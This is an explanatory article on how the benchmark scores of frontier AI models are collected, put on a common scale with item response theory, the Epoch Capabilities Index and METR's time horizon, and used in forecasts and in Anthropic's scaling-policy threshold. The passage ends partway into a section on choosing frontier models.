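# Trends and cycles in the benchmark scores of frontier AI models

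## What a history of benchmark scores contains

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or faults in real software that the model has to repair, and the score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Two common benchmarks are GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real projects. When developers release a model, they publish its benchmark scores, often dozens at a time. Analysts arrange these scores by date to estimate how fast AI is improving, much as an economist estimates growth from a series of output figures. Benchmark scores are much rougher data than output figures, and most of the difficulty of the subject comes from that.

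### Who produces the scores

Developers often run tests on their own models. An independent evaluator may run the same test again with its own settings, and some tests have a leaderboard, a public table of results that the test's makers or other outsiders maintain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps one of the most used collections of scores, uses all three sources. Of the 59 benchmarks in its combined index, it runs 13 itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Those 14 are nearly all older tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU.

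Different testers can get different scores for the same model on the same test. When Epoch AI compared the published code for running GPQA Diamond, it found that each group worded the prompt differently and that some let the model answer with more randomness than others. Even so, most developers' reported scores on that test were close to those from Epoch AI's own runs. Scores on other tests vary more. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) estimate that rerunning a test changes a score by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the harness (the software that gives the model the tasks and marks its answers) changes it by more than 5.

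Outside checks also come late. Amin (2026) compiled scores for 34 models from ten developers in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* and puts the delay at weeks to months. The newest scores in any series, which forecasters care about most, therefore come largely from developers' reports on their own models.

### A table that is mostly empty

The whole public record of benchmark scores fits in one table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built such a table by starting from a few recent models, reading every official document about them, adding each further model those documents mentioned, and then searching the main leaderboards. In May 2026 the table had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) held a score. Merging near-duplicates and dropping rows and columns with few scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks,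 with 23.3% of the cells filled. A much stricter cut, to 41 models and 69 benchmarks, still left more than half of the table blank.

It is hard to tell how many of the scores come from the models' own developers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write in one place that roughly half of the values come from outside the model's own developer, and in another that about four in five come from the developer's own materials. Both figures could be right if the larger one includes scores that a rival published as a comparison in its own release announcement, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not make clear whether it does.

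*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiles scores for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, covering 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. MMLU has scores for 77% of the models and SWE-bench Verified for 21%. The missing scores follow a pattern, because old tests drop out of use before the late models arrive and new tests did not exist when the early models came out. Two models from opposite ends of the period may therefore have almost no tests in common.

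A recorded score can also reflect a choice between several reported values. When sources disagree, Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the score in the developer's release announcement to any leaderboard's. Epoch AI takes the highest score a model reached under any setting, because it wants the upper end of what the model can do. Both rules are defensible, and both favour higher scores.

### How this differs from an ordinary time series

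Unlike an unemployment rate, which comes out every month in the same units and from much the same survey, benchmark scores arrive only when somebody releases a model. Epoch AI lists the dates of models that set a record among those without long step-by-step reasoning. Between 13 May 2024 and 27 February 2025, the gaps between successive records were 38, 96, 28, 50, 56 and 22 days. Release dates reflect commercial decisions as well as technical ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had by November 2026 trained several models that it had not released, including three it finished between July and October of that year. A series built on release dates records the abilities of such models late or not at all.

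Later models also depend on earlier ones. Developers build each model to improve on the last, train it on much the same text as their rivals use, and aim for high scores on tests whose contents and reputation they know. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, which inflates the correlation between any two tests. Thirty models therefore provide much less information than thirty independent observations would.

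The measuring instrument itself wears out, because a percentage cannot go above 100.

### Saturation

A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this idea into a number. They take the best score on a test, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, both as fractions, and ask whether the gap between them is large compared with the uncertainty that comes from having only *n* questions:

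$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}, \qquad S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

The index *S* is near 1 when the top five models' scores are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are far apart. On a hypothetical 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the gap is 2 points, the uncertainty *SE* is 7.5 points, and *S* is 0.93. If the scores were 80% and 60%, *S* would be about 0.14.

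Of the 60 language benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends heavily on the formula, which divides by the square root of *n* where textbook statistics would divide by *n*, to keep a few enormous tests from dominating. With the textbook version, the invented test above would drop from 0.93 to 0.24. Akhtar and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category of saturation. The finding that larger tests saturate less also follows partly from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller *SE*. Age has a modest effect at most. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, a difference that was not statistically significant.

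Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge another limit of the index. It measures how closely scores bunch together and uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models bunched at 40% would look as saturated as five at 97%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation, and it can end when a new kind of model arrives.

On real tests, saturation is hard to distinguish from stagnation because nobody knows exactly what the highest attainable score is. In Amin's data, which stop in March 2026, the five best models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 1.3 points of one another, less than a rerun can shift a score, while their GPQA Diamond scores spanned 9.1 points. Their SWE-bench scores were only around 80%, which looks like stagnation, but the highest attainable score was also below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported faulty checks, which rejected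 correct solutions, in many of the tasks models kept failing. The problem was worse in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the main part of the first version at 43%, which leaves an attainable maximum of roughly 57%.

When a benchmark stops being useful, the field replaces it. MMLU gave way to the harder MMLU-Pro, and other groups wrote tests with fresh questions or deliberately difficult ones, such as Humanity's Last Exam. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern and stresses that the successors have no common scale of difficulty. It does not say whether benchmarks now become obsolete faster than they used to, because no one has the dated histories to show it. In a long series, a score of 60% in 2022 and a score of 60% in 2026 usually come from different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

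### Six terms

An invented test of 100 questions illustrates the vocabulary. The best score on it is 20 in January and rises by about one point a month.

That steady climb is the *trend*, the lasting and slowly changing part of a series. By the following January the trend is 32, even if the best score did not change in some months and jumped in others.

A *cycle* is a departure from the trend that builds up, fades, and then recurs, so a single episode does not count. For example, a new generation of models might score four points above the trend line, the line might catch up over the next four months, and then another generation might do the same.

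A *structural break* is a date at which the level or the slope of the trend changes. If the score rises one point a month until September and two points a month from then on, the slope has changed. If the score jumps eight points in September and then resumes its old pace, the level has changed. For the first few months, nobody can distinguish either kind of break from the upswing of a cycle.

*Measurement noise* is variation in a score that is unrelated to the model's ability. For example, the same model might score 41 on a test on Monday and 43 on Tuesday.

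A *revision* is a change to a published number. For example, a benchmark's makers may find wrong answers in the key and regrade every model, raising a score published as 30 in November to 36. A trend line fitted in December would then have a different slope if refitted, although no model has changed. Careful analysts therefore record the data vintage, which is the version of the dataset that was available on a given date.

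*Selection* means that the scores on record are not a representative sample of all the scores that exist. If a developer runs its model on ten tests and publishes only the seven on which it leads, the average of the published scores will be too high even though each score is accurate. Agreement between developers' figures and independent reruns, which Epoch AI found for GPQA Diamond, does not rule this out, because it only checks published scores. Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick and counters this with its own runs and with leaderboards, which report results whatever the outcome.

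### One equation

These pieces fit together in a simple sum:

**reported score = shared trend + departure linked to the release + effect of the particular test + noise**

and the score is observed only if somebody reports it.

Suppose the shared trend is at 50 on the day a model is released. The model is unusually good for its date (+4), the test is hard (−10), and the run was lucky (+1), so the model scores 45. If nobody publishes that score, its cell in the table stays blank.

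An analyst sees only the score of 45 and has to separate its parts by comparing it with other scores. If one model scores above the trend line on many tests at once, the excess is probably due to the release, while a low score from every model on one test is due to the test. Both comparisons need models that were scored on the same tests, and an almost empty table has too few of them.

Simple addition also breaks down near a ceiling, since a model at 98% cannot gain four points. One remedy is to convert each percentage *s* to log(*s*/(100 − *s*)) before adding. On that scale, a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly twice as large as a rise from 50% to 60%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use this conversion in a similar method, which adds an overall level, an offset for the model, an offset for the test, and a correction for how the two interact. When they hid known scores and used the method to predict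 them, the typical error was 4.6 points. A sum of this kind therefore describes the public record reasonably well, though errors of that size would exceed many of the differences between successive releases.

A dispute about the pace of AI usually concerns one term in the equation. Comparing scores from different tests requires an estimate of the test effect. Whether progress is speeding up, and whether it is the same everywhere, are questions about the shared trend. Claims that gains come in waves are about the departure linked to the release. Later corrections change the reported score on the left side, usually because someone has found an error in the test or in how it was run. Selective reporting affects which scores enter the history.

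### What rests on the answer

Forecasters rely a good deal on the trend term. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. One of the forecasters moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. With that change, a sixteenfold increase, which is four doublings, takes six months less.

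Company policy can depend on the same kind of estimate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards that more capable models require, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had to clarify the wording because readers could also take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity.

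After an eleven-week investigation, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, according to the Indian Express. The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes the threshold of 2. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of a combined benchmark index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's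 early-warning threshold.

The rule covers expected as well as observed progress, so an extrapolation from past scores can count towards it. Anthropic's statement was more cautious than Cotra's reading. Cotra notes that the company wrote in a securities filing, in the same week as METR's report, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

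## Putting scores from different tests on one scale

Anthropic's threshold compares the current pace of progress with the pace some years ago, but the two periods share almost no benchmarks. Comparing them requires a scale that outlasts any single test. Analysts mostly use either Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or METR's time horizon. The two look very different on a chart, but both use the same short formula from educational testing.

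### Item response theory

Examiners often have to compare students who sat different papers. Item response theory (IRT) makes this possible by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the two-parameter version, the probability *p* that a test-taker gets a question right is

$$p = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The symbol *θ* (theta) stands for the test-taker's ability, *b* for the question's difficulty and *a* for its slope. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and only the difference between them matters, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The logistic function *σ* is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the slope is steep, nearly everyone above a certain ability answers correctly and nearly everyone below it fails.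 If the slope is zero, everyone has an even chance, so the question doesn't help to tell them apart.

If the slope is 1, a model scores 50% when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units higher and 95% at three. Each step in ability is the same size, but the score rises by 23 points, then 15, then 7. Someone who plotted only the percentages would conclude that progress was slowing down.

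Rearranging the formula shows what stays constant:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a(\theta - b)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, the same conversion that Zeng and Papailiopoulos apply to percentages. One extra unit of ability adds *a* to it, whether the model's score is low or high.

A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes, because nobody observes them directly. It starts from guesses, works out the score that the formula predicts for each filled cell of the table, and adjusts the guesses until the predictions and scores agree as closely as possible. The calculation skips empty cells, so the method can use an incomplete table as long as the tests have some test-takers in common.

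An example with three models and two tests shows how the linking works. Both tests have a slope of 1. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 73%. Model B scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Model C takes only the hard test and scores 50%. By the formula, A is one unit above the easy test and B is three units above it. B is also one unit below the hard test, so the hard test is four units above the easy one. C is level with the hard test, so C is three units more able than A, although they have no test in common. B is the only link between the two tests, so any error in its score on either test, such as from luck, carries over into the estimated distance between A and C.

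The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the analyst has to choose both, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the distances between them, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. The predictions also stay the same if the analyst doubles every ability and difficulty and halves every slope.

Ability in this sense is also defined by the formula. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that evaluators who replace average accuracy with an IRT ability adopt a different theory of capability, often without saying so.

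### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind applied this to AI by treating each whole benchmark as if it were a single question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

where *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* the benchmark's slope. The slope is low when a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, because models then climb it slowly. With whole benchmarks as the items, the team could work from published totals and did not need anybody's answers to individual questions. Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They left out models with three scores or fewer and looked for the values that made the squared differences between predicted and actual scores smallest,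 with a mild penalty on extreme values.

Some pairs of tests have few models in common. An early data table from Epoch AI covers three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K and has no score on the other two. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath and has no score on GSM8K. Only five models in the table have scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, and near the top or bottom of a test, a point or two of noise can change the estimated ability a lot. The distance between Mistral 7B and GPT-5 on the index therefore has to come largely from other benchmarks with more useful overlap.

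Ho and colleagues suspect a related error at the top of the scale. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks.

#### Anchors

To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1.60, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the version of June 2024) at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The public index shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For the values of 2025, the conversion is roughly

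$$\text{ECI} \approx 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - 1.81}{2.65 - 1.81}$$

GPT-4's converted score is 125, close to the 125.7 in Epoch AI's early table. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the original scale but 1.2 times on the public one, so the ratio of two ECI scores has no meaning. The conversion preserves the ratios between gaps, so on both scales the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is five times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

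Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that single values are meaningless by themselves, but that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The anchors do not guarantee this, and two indices with the same anchors can still disagree. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent refit, uses the same two anchors but gets different values, partly because it uses other benchmarks and treats each setting of a model as a separate test-taker.

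#### The present index

The index now reports scores for 264 models, based on 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes two adjustments to the raw scores. If guessing alone earns marks, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing earns zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw 40% becomes 20%, because the model earned 15 of the 75 points above the 25% expected from guessing. If a known share of a benchmark's questions is faulty, Epoch AI scales the scores up so that the highest attainable score becomes 100%. On the old version of FrontierMath, which had a 43% error rate, a raw 40% becomes about 70%.

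A model then needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Scores outside that range give only a rough estimate of where a model falls on the scale. A model that qualifies keeps its extreme scores as well.

The *Methodology* also gives an example of how the slope affects scores. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model family that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The increase on ARC-AGI is more than twice as large, although the gain in ability is the same.

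Epoch AI has changed how it calculates uncertainty. It used to use a bootstrap, which draws scores from the dataset at random, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, then fits the whole system again, and repeats this many times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results marked the ends of a 90% interval. The present version uses a Bayesian fit, which starts with a wide range of possible values for every ability, difficulty and slope and narrows each range according to the scores. Each benchmark has its own noise level, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If the typical error is 10 points for a model that should score 50%, it is 6 points for one that should score 90%. The reported ECI is the average of the remaining range, and the 90% interval still runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

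Some of these intervals are wide compared with the differences between successive models. In Epoch AI's data on record-setting models, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released two weeks earlier, has an ECI of 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3, which overlaps o3's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they define the scale, so any error in the estimated distance between them affects every other model's score.

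The intervals are for a model's ability, not its score on a particular test. Four models in the early table had an ECI between 138.3 and 138.6, but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME differed widely. OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium setting scored 64%, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored 42% and 40%. The intervals also don't show whether a single number can describe a model adequately. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for single fields such as mathematics. Its *Domain-specific ECI* keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' abilities.

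### METR's time horizon

METR pays people to do tasks and times them, so it doesn't have to estimate how hard the tasks are for a model. Its current suite has about 230 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take a person anywhere from about a second to almost 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that for most tasks the recorded time is the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals took in successful attempts. The times for the rest are based mainly on experts' estimates. The professionals lack the background knowledge of someone already working on the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

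Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR assumes that the probability of success falls with the logarithm of the human time *t* along a logistic curve:

$$p = \sigma(\beta(\log h - \log t))$$

This is the IRT formula again, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. The slope *β* belongs to the AI model here and not to the task. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Solving the equation for another success rate *p* gives

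$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad t_{80\%} = h\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each AI model, choosing the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. The tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four single-task families, instead of the 16 it would equal without weighting.

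METR computes the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and then recomputes the weights and refits the curve. Repeating this many times produces a spread of horizons. Resampling only the attempts would make the interval too narrow because the largest uncertainty, in METR's view, comes from which tasks are in the suite. The intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction.

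#### A worked case

For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, METR's corrected estimate of the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The formula for the 80% horizon then fixes the slope:

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta} = \frac{70}{719} \approx 0.097 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{1}{\beta} \approx 1.68 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta \approx 0.6$$

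With these two numbers, the curve gives a success rate for tasks of any length, such as about 98% for tasks that take a person one minute, 91% for 15 minutes, 66% for four hours and 37% for 30 hours. Each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same formula would put the 99% horizon at roughly 20 seconds. METR does not publish horizons for such high success rates, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and the results would be very sensitive to broken tasks.

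A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish much faster. The model's chance of success on a particular 12-hour task may also be far from 50%. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

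#### How firm the estimate is

The logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very easy task, but real models occasionally do. These failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. METR tested this by editing Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited model is strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The data do little to constrain the curve at longer task lengths because no task in the suite takes more than 30 hours.

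METR then tried about ten other reasonable ways of drawing the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon, and most of the alternatives made the 50% horizon shorter. The estimates for most other models varied less. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of AI research tasks on which it did exceptionally well. Leaving them out changed the 50% horizon of most models by only 5 to 10%.

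The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are the most likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's figure by 25 to 40%, but METR has little confidence in the exact size of the correction. METR also warns on its public page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These problems are worst for the newest models, which matter most for extending the trend.

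### A flat stretch between two and thirty minutes

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that a tenfold longer task is always harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's own data, 228 tasks attempted by 26 AI models. Their starting point was a version of the formula in which all models share one slope, which METR had found to predict unseen tasks best. They then replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

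$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the ability of AI model *j*, and *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, constrained never to go down. All 26 models share the same *f*. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each model and found no improvement, probably because there was too little data to fit each one well.

A second version is closer to full IRT. Each task has its own difficulty, which depends on human time through *f* but also varies with the task's family and the task itself. This version also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to have the same outcome. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the groups of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A sixth attempt at one task therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at another.

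A more flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a simpler one, so a fair comparison tests how well each predicts other data. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four groups and predicted the results of the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), and with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

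The shared curve climbs almost evenly from seconds to about two minutes, is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, and then climbs again. A 30-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one. A model that can do half of the three-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do half of the 30-minute ones, which raises its time horizon tenfold. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, and the two increases have the same height on METR's chart, but the second requires a much larger gain in ability.

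The improvement comes mostly from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate lies outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest models, the three versions give nearly the same horizons, so the correction changes little at the current frontier. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, since their formulas do not use release dates. They also take the human times as given, although 29% are experts' estimates. Noise in these times could account for part of the flat stretch.

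Nguyen and Fithian took the abilities *α* from their second version, without converting them into minutes, and rescaled them to fit METR's published horizons. The match was almost perfect (an R², the share of variation explained, of 0.996) and visibly closer than the match with their own corrected horizons. METR's straight line may therefore be a very good measure of the models' general ability on the suite, but with labels in minutes that are somewhat wrong in the middle of the scale.

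### Does the shape of a trend depend on the scale?

Suppose a series of models gains one unit of ability every year, and two tests both have a slope of 1 but difficulties of 0 and 3.

| Year | Ability | Odds of success on the easy test | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 50% |

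Ability rises in a straight line, while the odds grow exponentially. Scores rise at a slowing rate on the easy test and at an increasing rate on the hard one. The columns all show the same progress, with the models in the same order.

A rescaling that keeps the models in the same order can still turn a straight trend line into a curve, or a curve into a straight line. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Vaintrob, 2026) applies this objection to raw percentages. A rise of 20 points on FrontierMath, about 60 problems out of 300, could mean that the models' mathematical ability grew unusually fast, or that they learned one trick that solves 60 similar problems. The percentage is the same in both cases because it depends on how many problems of each kind the test's makers chose to include.

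Combining many tests with IRT does not settle which scale to use. If every ability *θ* is replaced by e<sup>θ</sup>, every difficulty is transformed in the same way, and the formula is rewritten to take logarithms first, the predicted scores stay the same, so no benchmark result could favour one version over the other. METR uses the rewritten formula, with minutes in place of e<sup>θ</sup>. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, therefore describes the nearly straight line of the ECI chart and METR's exponential curve as essentially one picture with a transformed axis.

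The data bear Lewis out. Ho and colleagues compared their ability estimates with METR's horizons and found a good fit (an R² of 0.85) for

$$\text{time horizon} = \exp(3.69 \times C - 4.58)$$

With the horizon in minutes, this gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, compared with about 4 in METR's data. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of ability, or about 4.5 ECI points, compared with the figure of about 5 that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

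A gain can look much larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in minutes or doublings. METR estimates 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. The 426-minute gain was larger than the distance from zero to Claude Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 6 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Lewis finds it absurd to measure ability in minutes and suggests that the exponential trend is largely a fact about people, because the time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them. The best argument for minutes is economic. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth something like twice as much.

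Lewis also questions whether the ECI's own intervals are equal. They depend on the logistic curve, which is a convention, and on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, only shifted and stretched. If the shape can differ between benchmarks, the scores fix little more than the order of the models. Lewis considers the choice of curve alone a fairly minor problem, since a different curve would change the details of the chart but not its broad trend. A more serious worry is that people write benchmarks to separate the models they have at the time. If new tests concentrate on an ever narrower band of ability, constant progress could look faster or slower than it is, and the fit can distinguish this effect from a real change in pace only by assuming a common shape.

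#### The reply from human time

Vaintrob worries less about METR's time horizon than about most benchmarks, because it estimates a quantity that exists outside the test. It is measured in minutes, a scale with a true zero and a fixed unit, and anyone can check it by giving the model new tasks of known length.

There is some evidence that the time a task takes humans also tracks its difficulty for machines. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of individual tasks from the successes and failures of AI models, without using human times. The estimated difficulties had a nearly linear relation to the logarithm of METR's recorded human times, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty on this IRT scale corresponded to a task 2.26 times as long, or slightly more than one doubling of human time.

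The line runs from seconds to a day, so it can have a high R² despite the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. Tasks longer than those in the current suite may not follow the line. Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor of AI success. Nguyen and Fithian cite two examples, METR's own trial with video-understanding tasks and a study of a broad range of workplace tasks.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. According to Lewis, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks taken from METR's own code. If experts took a tenth of the recorded time on every task, every horizon would shrink tenfold and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change shape only if experts' advantage grew or shrank with task length, which is quite possible.

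*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) proposes another outside unit besides human time, measuring difficulty in bits. Its puzzles ask a model to continue a sequence, and a puzzle's difficulty depends on the length of the shortest description of the underlying rule and the computation needed to apply it. Each additional bit roughly doubles the search needed to find the answer. In a trial with 12 AI models, puzzles with more bits of difficulty had lower success rates (a rank correlation of −0.79), and the resulting abilities correlated with the ECI at 0.76. This method lets a test-maker state a puzzle's difficulty before any model has solved it, which IRT cannot do. But as with minutes, people can dispute whether each doubling of search effort makes a model "equally much better".

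#### The reply from prediction

A scale is also more trustworthy if it predicts results that the analyst has held back. Nguyen and Fithian could run this kind of test because human time is observable. A bent line predicted success rates on unseen tasks better than a straight one did. But no such test can choose between a horizon in minutes and its logarithm, or between an ability and any order-preserving rescaling of it, because the predictions are identical.

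The choice of scale matters more for some claims than for others. A forecast that the best model on a certain date will complete half of all 20-hour software tasks is the same on every scale, provided that the analyst converts the trend line along with the points. Claims about speed depend more on the scale. The finding that Anthropic's models have recently improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate is a ratio of two slopes on an index of this type. Changing the index's zero or unit does not affect the ratio, but changing the relative size of its points does. For example, if an index rose from 130 to 140 in one year and from 140 to 159 in the next, the gains would be 10 and 19 points. But if each point above 140 represented half as much progress as a point below it, the gains would be equivalent to 10 and 9.5 points, with no acceleration. An analyst could not rule out that reading from the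 benchmark scores alone.

Anyone who takes that view needs to explain why the scale would shrink at that particular place. This is harder to explain when scales built in different ways agree. The ECI and the time horizon were at first fairly independent checks on each other, but they are less so now that METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

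## Choosing which models count as the frontier

Once every model has a score on a common scale, analysts must choose which models to include in the trend line. Most models in Epoch AI's index were not the best available when they were released, so a line through all of them would mix the progress of the best models with that of small, cheap ones. Analysts therefore use a frontier series, the best score so far at each date, built from the models that set a new record when released. They can build this series in several ways, and the choice changes the slope of the trend.

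### Four ways to prepare the same scores

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared each measure of ability in four ways to check that its comparison of growth curves did not depend on how the measure was prepared.

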